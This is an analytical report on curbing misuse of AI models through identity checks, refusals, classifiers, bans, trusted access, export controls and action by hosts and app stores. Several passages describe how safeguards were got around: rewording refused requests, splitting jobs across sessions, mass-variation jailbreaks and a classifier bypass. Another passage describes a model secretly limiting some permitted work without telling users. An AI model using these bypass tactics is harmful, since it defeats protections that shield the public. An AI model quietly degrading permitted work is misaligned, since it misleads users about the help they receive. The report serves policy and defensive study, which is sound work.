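### Identity checks and refusals

A provider can ask for a phone number, a payment card or an identity document before it gives someone access. Anthropic can require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check.

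A well-funded group can get past sign-up checks at modest expense. Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses. Three Iranian propaganda groups signed up with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, but named their locations and institutions in conversations with Claude.

Document checks are harder to pass, but GTG-50020, the criminal who attacked AI companies, had already found ways to get verified accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces. The criminal tricked people into completing genuine identity checks, then took over their verified sessions. Anyone with a stolen key avoids the checks because the rightful owner has already passed them.

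Refusals are cheaper for a provider and require nothing from the user, but they depend on what can be inferred from the conversation. Claude refused nine of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of malware and phishing pages, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-30006. The safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions.

Other users reworded their requests. A company selling an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia negotiated milder wording whenever Claude refused. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator switched to a version based on anonymous sources. Anthropic doesn't say whether that version still named anyone.

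### Classifiers and false alarms

An attacker who persuades a model to cooperate may still have to get past a classifier. Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers for Fable 5, a frontier model it released in June 2026. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is open only to vetted users. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, a weaker Claude model answers instead. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that this happened in under 5% of sessions at launch.

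Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and explains that many jailbreaks get only slightly past a classifier. With a wide margin, a slight bypass gives the attacker nothing dangerous. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, which opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found one for Fable.

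Wide margins produce many false alarms because malicious requests are rare. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of every million requests are malicious, and that a classifier blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It would block 99 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocked would be legitimate.

With Fable, this affected biologists most, because the model blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these blocks by about 85% in the company's tests, mainly by letting through everyday health and education questions. Fable still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so it isn't usable for professional biology or drug development.

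Programmers have had false alarms too. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, that version's hacking safeguards interrupt Claude Code sessions about 60% less often than the previous version's. Part of that drop comes from a rule change rather than a more accurate classifier, because Fable 5.1 may now look for security flaws, though it may not write exploits for them.

### Have attackers misused Fable or Mythos?

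Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026. Strong classifiers may explain this, but so may other factors. Fable was on sale for only about nine weeks of that period, and very few organisations could use Mythos. Fable's price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens might deter criminals who pay for access, though not those using a stolen key. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

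Zhipu's (Z.ai's) attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills for GLM-5.3 is better evidence, because it shows what happened when a skilled team tried. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards hindered the attempt so much that Zhipu gave up. Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

Fable's classifiers kept Zhipu from getting what it wanted from Fable, but Zhipu still collected hacking solutions from the other company's model. How much the classifiers achieved depends on how much worse those solutions were than Fable's would have been, and Anthropic doesn't compare the two.

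### Where classifiers held in biology

Anthropic also describes five cases of biological research that could support either medicine or weapons. It doesn't claim that any of the researchers intended harm, and it withholds their names, so outsiders can't check its judgement of how dangerous the work was.

The classifiers worked as Anthropic designed them to in two of the cases. In May 2026, they blocked every request for help with a grant application proposing to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The requests came through the platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. In the other case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers confined this work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judges that these gave limited, mostly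 clerical help.

The bird flu researcher had to accept a worse assistant. The operator of the virologists' platform found a better way around the block by adding a feature that sent sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models. It also tested new versions of the software to make sure those questions never reached Claude. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its papers, which described the changes to the virus in less alarming terms.

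Anthropic's classifiers did not stop the other three projects. A customer of a relay service had Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop novices from making known weapons, so they did not block most of this new work.

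A stricter classifier would have blocked these projects along with a lot of legitimate medicine. Anthropic reviewed one month of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that providers can offer frontier biology safely only through trusted access, because a classifier can't reliably detect a skilled user's intent.

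### Why splitting a job works

Hacking poses the same problem on a smaller scale. A login page, a program that records keystrokes and a script that uploads files all have honest uses, so a provider that checks each request separately must either allow these pieces or block many honest programmers.

A provider that can see the requests together has much more evidence. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to request each piece of the job. After one such request, the chance that the sender is an attacker is still only 2 in 10,000. If the requests count as independent evidence, each further one doubles the odds, and after 14 the chance is about 62%. But if the attacker spreads the 14 requests evenly over seven accounts, the chance for each account is only 4 in 10,000. The numbers are again invented, but they show why a provider has to store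 requests and work out which accounts belong to the same user.

Storing requests also helps a provider detect attackers who try the same thing repeatedly. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a jailbreaking method in which attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a request in the hope that one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider that discarded every request immediately would have no record of the earlier failures.

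### What data retention costs customers

Many business customers used to have zero data retention, meaning the provider didn't keep their requests or the model's answers. The virologists' platform used a service with zero retention to hide its content, and its customers could still reach Claude through that service after Anthropic banned the operator's accounts.

From June 2026, Anthropic required conversations with Fable, Mythos and any later models of similar ability to be stored for 30 days. It says that staff can't read these conversations by default, that only a small group may review flagged ones, and that reviewers can't alter the log of who looked at what. Thirty days would cover most of the hacking campaigns described earlier. A spy who paused for longer could still escape notice if no conversation was flagged before the records expired.

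Banks, hospitals and law firms have strong reasons to object, since they may have legal duties to control who holds their clients' information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise the company developed with more than 100 customers. The customer keeps the records in its own cloud storage, Anthropic's software searches them for misuse, and the customer's staff review anything it flags.

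This should work well when a thief is using a company's stolen key, because the alert goes to the victim. If the customer were a front for the attacker, the alert would go to the attacker, so Anthropic has to choose its customers carefully. Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable without retention until the new system was ready, which gave up some of its ability to detect misuse.

### Linking accounts to one operator

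A provider can connect accounts through shared internet addresses, payment details, software and working habits. This can reveal an operation even when most of its accounts look harmless on their own. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was developing an attack drone swarm, and eight of those accounts had done only ordinary freelance work. A man in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 accounts.

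Relay services make linking harder because they mix different customers' requests. Accounts that Alibaba used, for example, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that attributes every request from such an account to one customer may accuse the wrong one. If it bans the whole relay, many people who only wanted cheap access will lose it.

Anthropic tries to trace relay accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can ban them together. Even that may not be enough, since Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. If each of the 5,000 accounts had cost $20, replacing them all would have cost $100,000. That is about 1% of the $7.6 million that Alibaba's exchanges would have cost at the five cents each assumed earlier.

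### How often would bans have to come?

Bans are the most common penalty. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts and receiving 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it banned 1.45 million accounts and reversed 1,700 of the 52,000 bans that users appealed. These figures don't show how many bans were mistaken, because Anthropic decided the appeals itself and some honest users probably never appealed. They also cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many attackers Anthropic stopped.

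For an attacker, a ban matters if it makes another option more attractive. The number of bans a month that would make switching worthwhile is:

n = (A − U + V) ÷ B

- A is the monthly cost of the alternative.
- U is what the attacker now pays for usage each month.
- V is how much more the commercial model is worth to the attacker each month because it is better.
- B is the cost of each ban.

Suppose an attacker spends $1,000 a month on a commercial model and values its extra ability over an open-weight model at $5,000. A company hosting the open-weight model would charge $400 for the same work, which is about the price ratio AISI found between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Renting six chips to run the open-weight model more privately would cost $10,000. If replacing a banned account takes $20 and an hour of work worth $50, each ban costs the attacker $70. All these numbers are assumptions except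 the price ratio and the chip rental.

| What a ban costs the attacker | Bans a month before a hosted open-weight model is cheaper | Bans a month before rented chips are cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| $70: an account and an hour | 63 | 200 |
| $550: a $300 verified account and five hours | 8 | 26 |
| $5,070: an account, an hour and $5,000 of lost work | 1 | 3 |

If accounts are cheap, the provider would need to ban this attacker about twice a day to make an open-weight model the better choice. An attacker who automated registration and saved the hour's work could tolerate 220 bans a month. Making accounts harder to replace helps a lot, and so does timing a ban to interrupt valuable work. But as open-weight models improve, V shrinks, so the attacker will switch after fewer bans and lose less by switching.

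Some attackers prepare for bans. PROMPTSPY is Android malware that uses Gemini to operate a victim's phone. Its operators can send it a new key after it is installed, unlike PROMPTFLUX, which has a single built-in key. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google has disabled the assets connected with PROMPTSPY, but revoking one key wouldn't have been enough.

A late ban may also leave the attacker with a finished product. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding its purpose and splitting the work across sessions. Anthropic blocked many of its requests and eventually banned its accounts. By then, the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

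### Trusted access

Under trusted access, a provider checks who users are instead of guessing what they intend. Guru and colleagues report that, on its most capable models, Anthropic blocks clearly prohibited hacking work, such as developing ransomware, and uses its Cyber Verification Program for riskier tasks that both attackers and defenders perform. A similar programme serves biologists, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted members of both programmes can now use that model.

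These schemes force an attacker to deceive the provider's vetting staff or steal access from someone who has passed vetting. Both are harder than opening an account, but verified users become attractive targets. Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes, though attempts by one group, GTG-50020, failed.

Vetting can also admit the wrong people. A record of reporting security flaws would normally count in an applicant's favour, but one ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the affiliate had broken into and extorted.

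Access restrictions harm honest users mainly by excluding them. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only a set of American organisations could use it. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI admits that its normal safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. An independent biologist or a small foreign security firm may have good reasons to use these models but no institution to vouch for them.

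### When the government controls access

The US government began to influence these decisions in June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order signed on 2 June, told officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking ability. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test. The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

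Early access gives officials time to test a model's safeguards and prepare defences, but it does not help identify an attacker who signs up after the public release. Whether a model qualifies also depends on its hacking ability, so a model dangerous only in biology could fall outside the framework.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

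The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that many weaker ones could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

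Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in routine programming. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable became available again the next day, after 19 days in which honest users could not use it either.

The legal basis for the action is uncertain. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

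The executive order does not require AI companies to identify their customers. The Commerce Department's letter came close to requiring this of Anthropic, because the company could have kept serving Americans only if it knew which users were American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

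### Objections to gatekeeping

Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the voluntary framework a licensing system in practice, pointing to Fable's suspension and to OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Newsday reported that OpenAI had temporarily limited that model to customers the government approved. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same criticism and adds that officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Unpublished rules are hard for developers to plan for, and a large company with staff in Washington will find it easier to learn what officials want.

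Providers' safeguards can favour large firms too. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its hacking safeguards by moving staff from other teams, which a small developer couldn't easily match. Providers can also use safeguards to hold back competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable restricted some work on developing frontier language models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and said it was trying not to help people who break its terms. After complaints, it apologised and made the restriction visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms. Hidden restrictions give attackers less to learn from, but they also leave honest users unable to tell whether a poor answer is the model's best.

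The objection that restricting access hampers defenders is well supported. Fable 5.1 still sends requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and some searches for flaws to weaker models, although defenders need to do all three. Verified defenders can avoid these limits, but a hospital's part-time technician may never apply for verification, while an attacker can use GLM-5.3 without anyone's permission.

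When providers restrict access to a model, they can still help defenders by offering a narrow service built on it. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. This gives a small company some of the model's defensive ability without the general access an attacker would want. But the product can't carry out a full penetration test, and an attacker might submit someone else's code to find its weaknesses.

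## What can hosts, app stores, resellers and courts stop?

Anyone can use GLM-5.3 without its developer's permission, but somebody still has to store the model file and send it to them. Other businesses help people find, install and pay for AI products. Any of these businesses can refuse to deal with a user or a seller, and a court can sometimes force it to refuse.

| Business | What it provides | What it can cut off | The usual way round |
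|---|---|---|---|
| Download site, such as Hugging Face | Storage for weights | A model's page or an account | Another site, or a copy that someone saved |
| Registry, such as Ollama's | A catalogue of models that run with one command | Easy installation | Manual set-up |
| Code-sharing site, such as GitHub | Storage for programs built on models | A program's page | Another site |
| Cloud reseller, such as Microsoft's Azure | Paid access to other companies' models | A customer's account | Another stolen or false account |
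| App store | Delivery to phones, and often payment | An app or its publisher | A disguised app or a website |
| Domain registry | The address of a website | The address | A new address |
| Payment firm | Card payments | A seller's income from cards | Cryptocurrency |

Hosts, app stores and resellers have the most power over people who want ready-made tools. A capable attacker can manage without a registry or an app store, and needs a download site only once.

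### Who makes and copies uncensored models?

In September 2026, 10a Labs published a study that traced uncensored models from their makers to the applications that use them. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and checked everything published by 15 prolific accounts. They found 17,727 candidates, of which GPT-5 rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The rest dated from January 2024 to early March 2026 and included 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 sets of harmful training data.

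Original uncensored models and copies of them come mostly from different accounts. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, usually just one each, and only 24% of those accounts also published copies. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. The largest made 36% by itself, partly in response to public requests. Another of the three copied more than 26,000 models, only a small share of them uncensored.

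10a Labs argues that when a site removes an original model, the same model usually remains available under another account or on another site, because each original has 2.4 copies on average.

That average exaggerates how well protected a typical model is. One producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the copies, or more than nine each. The other originals average about 1.9 copies each, and some presumably have none. An account may also hold several copies of the same model, which would all disappear if the site closed the account.

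The second-largest copier's account, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed it. 10a Labs does say that copies of the account's models persist elsewhere, which is plausible, but it gives no count and the study didn't test the claim.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* has better evidence. It searched five other sites for the 11,598 uncensored models it had identified on Hugging Face, and found 33% of them on at least one, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope. The search was by name and author, so it would have missed renamed copies. Even so, many of the models seem not to have spread, and removing those from Hugging Face might have made them hard to find for anyone who hadn't already downloaded a copy.

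Hugging Face could close the three accounts that made 52% of the copies, but 3,959 copies would remain, more than one for every original, along with the originals themselves. Other people could also take over the copying, because public tools, including a service run by Hugging Face, do the compression automatically. Hugging Face could block the use of its service on models labelled "uncensored". That would take little effort, but people could easily get round it.

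### Do more models lead to more applications?

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. Developers published about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140–188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the release of the tool that reduced uncensoring to a single command, so the tool can't have caused that initial acceleration. The tool did raise the output of original uncensored models from about 89 a month to 338.

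The researchers conclude that applications depend more on how easy models are to use than on how many are available. They point to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention it, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models in Ollama's catalogue, powers 30% of the applications.

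The timing doesn't prove that Ollama caused the growth. AI coding assistants were improving in the same months, so people were probably publishing more small applications of every kind. But if convenience matters this much, a registry has a lot of influence. Removing Dolphin from Ollama's catalogue would affect 499 applications. A skilled user could reinstall the model by hand in a few minutes, but some beginners would give up.

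The number of harmful applications is less certain. The study classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on a lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous. An AI model sorted the applications in a single pass, and the researchers neither had people check the results nor measured the error rate.

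For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, two security professionals spent a week reading similar projects by hand. They judged 14 of 229, or 6%, to be malicious. At that rate, about 100 of the 1,643 applications would be malicious, rather than 411 (25%). The two studies used different samples and definitions, so both figures could be right, but the 25% estimate is too uncertain to justify mass removals.

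Both studies also covered only public repositories, so a gang that keeps its tools private wouldn't appear in either. The public tools generally attract little attention. The 1,643 applications average about seven stars each, and a malware generator built on Dolphin had 25.

Ordinary businesses use the same supply chain. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models, paid Dolphin's creator to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model, and hobbyists then published 73 copies of it. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that used Venice's service or the model it had commissioned, including at least one clone of WormGPT. Venice openly sells access to one of its uncensored models for 20 cents per million input tokens, so a criminal has little reason to pay a forum seller $50 a month.

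### What must a host do?

Hosts mostly rely on complaints to find models that break their rules. As of August 2025, Hugging Face's moderators could delete such models but relied on users to report them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* treats uploading an uncensored model as a breach of Hugging Face's rules. If that is right, Hugging Face doesn't enforce its rules strictly, since thousands of models are advertised as uncensored. The researchers reported their findings to six hosts, and two of them, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised to act on the findings.

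Checking every upload would be a huge job. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face in March 2026. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 harmless models, people would have 1,000 false alarms to review. If the program relied on public descriptions, uploaders could also evade it by describing their models more vaguely, though that would at least make the models harder for users to find.

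The law doesn't require hosts to do much more than this. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires sites that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid complaint that someone published it without consent. The Act covers AI-made images, but not a model that could make them. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosts to deal with reports of illegal content, but not to monitor everything they store.

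Model licences could also give developers grounds to sue. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 52 websites using uncensored models, and 25 of those sites used a model whose licence restricts commercial use. However, an anonymous criminal would have little to fear from a lawsuit.

### How apps get past store review

App stores, unlike download sites, inspect products before publishing them. GTG-15001, the Chinese studio that ran dating apps on Claude, planned for this. Anthropic found documents describing a part of the apps' interface that switched on only during a store's review. The developers changed the names in the code for each of more than 20 versions so that the stores' similarity checks wouldn't link them. The apps could also send customers to outside payment companies, and the studio could use its own server to hide this feature during a review.

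Customers got a different product from the one the reviewers saw. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but about three in four profiles were AI personas with instructions never to admit that they were automated. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or roughly 94 for each of the 25,000 users Anthropic counted. Users had a message quota and bought coins to get more. The software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

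A more careful review before publication probably wouldn't have caught this, because the studio controlled what reviewers saw. After publication, a store also gathers evidence such as complaints, refund requests and the publisher's bank details. Anthropic gave Apple and Google the publishers' identities and an account of how the apps avoided review, but its report doesn't say what they did. The studio ran its servers on Google's cloud, so Google had more than one way to stop it.

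### What happened to "nudify" services?

"Nudify" services use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. Google Play's rules forbid apps that claim to undress people, and Apple's forbid pornography, so the main problem in the stores is enforcement. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Eight were in Apple's store and five in Google's (TechSpot, 2026, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*).

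The letters covered a small part of the supply. A later *Wired* investigation found a network of more than 400 apps that could make sexual deepfakes. The stores still hosted them in December, according to *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026). Sherman, who works for the campaign group UltraViolet, also cites an estimate that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion from nudify apps. But that estimate includes Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, so much of the money probably came from other uses.

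Prosecutors have also targeted websites. In *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026), the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced a court-ordered seizure of sites that had turned images of about 1,200 people into pornography. Lane (2026) reports in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* that the case began with one victim's complaint. Prosecutors had charged nobody by then, and the district attorney, Alvin Bragg, said that many similar sites were still running. Most of the victims were public figures, but Greig (2026) reports in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* that Bragg also knew of domestic violence cases in which partners had threatened to release deepfakes.

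Seizing a site's address stops customers from finding it, but the operator keeps the pictures and software and can buy a new address for a few dollars. Both news reports appeared within a day of the announcement, too early to show whether any of the 12 sites came back. Bragg was also interested in the companies that host such material. Pursuing them could have a longer effect, because moving a large site to a new host is harder than changing its address.

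Payment companies can push a site to ban models without going to court, but users can move those models to another site. In May 2025, Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

### What did suing Storm-2139 achieve?

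The best-documented lawsuit over resold AI access is Microsoft's case against a network it calls Storm-2139. Members of the network found keys that customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud had left exposed online, used them to reach image generators and other AI services, and resold the access with instructions for bypassing the safeguards. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who often made sexual images of celebrities.

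In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website their network depended on. Members of the network then began guessing at one another's real names. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and several apparently wrote to those lawyers to blame other members. One email described a proxy with over 3,500 users, a figure that Microsoft doesn't confirm. In February 2025, the company named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer people to the police.

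Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* reports that the seizure cut off the group's income. It doesn't report how many customers left or where they went, and it mentions no arrests or judgment, although it does for some other cases report arrests and prison sentences. The customers may have had other options, since the security news site teiss reports evidence that the network had also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google. The wider trade continued, and the attacks recorded in the *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* study began about a year after the lawsuit.

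Two of Microsoft's other cases better show what a seizure can do. Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to criminals. After Microsoft seized the group's infrastructure, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%. Microsoft could measure this because the sign-ups were for its own services, but it doesn't say how long the drop lasted. Fox Tempest sold digital signatures that made malware look like trustworthy software. *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that when Microsoft disrupted the service, its operators tried to move their customers to another signing service.

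Seizing a reseller's website interrupts all its customers at once. They may lose money they have already paid, and they have to find another seller in a market full of scams. This is a bigger setback than losing a single cheap account. But closing a reseller has little effect on capable attackers who arrange their own access, like those described earlier.

### Would restricting Chinese models help?

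In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees proposed controls on companies that build open-weight models into their products. Their report followed a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The inquiry also considered whether American developers offered a good enough alternative (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

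The chairs found that this use was widespread and hard to trace. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid the developers, so sales figures are a poor measure of how many businesses use these models. Someone can rename a model and put it in another product without disclosing where it came from.

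According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report makes 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. If a company discovered a dangerous flaw in a model, the list would help it find where the model is running. Replacing the model could still take a while. DoorDash estimated six months for one of its own.

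These two measures would do little to stop attackers. The chairs warn about a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in autumn 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model, and rules about what American contractors may install would not have affected them. The House Homeland Security Committee report itself says that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to remove the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model.

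In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts called the inquiry politically driven and warned of higher costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a state newspaper and hardly neutral, but the warning about costs is reasonable, because the chairs themselves accept that no American open-weight model yet matches the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility.

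### Who else needs an uncensored model?

Many people have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. A penetration tester may need working attack code, and a crime novelist may want realistic dialogue for a villain. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 390 uncensored models advertised for medical advice or anatomy.

Some models are also called "uncensored" in the ordinary political sense. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to discuss subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. A host that deleted every model described as uncensored could delete that one too.

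Another objection is that private companies would decide what people may publish. A court normally has to give reasons, and a defendant can appeal. A payment firm can ruin a lawful business without giving reasons or allowing an appeal, and the business may have no practical alternative. But victims of fake nude images can't always wait for a court, so there is a good case for letting companies act first, as long as the people affected can challenge the decision.

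Hosts could avoid some of these problems by judging applications instead of models. 10a Labs points out that a model's page gives little information about how people use the model, while an application's description often makes its purpose clear. A host has good grounds to remove a program advertised for writing malware or undressing strangers in photos, but much weaker grounds to remove a model just because it answers every question.
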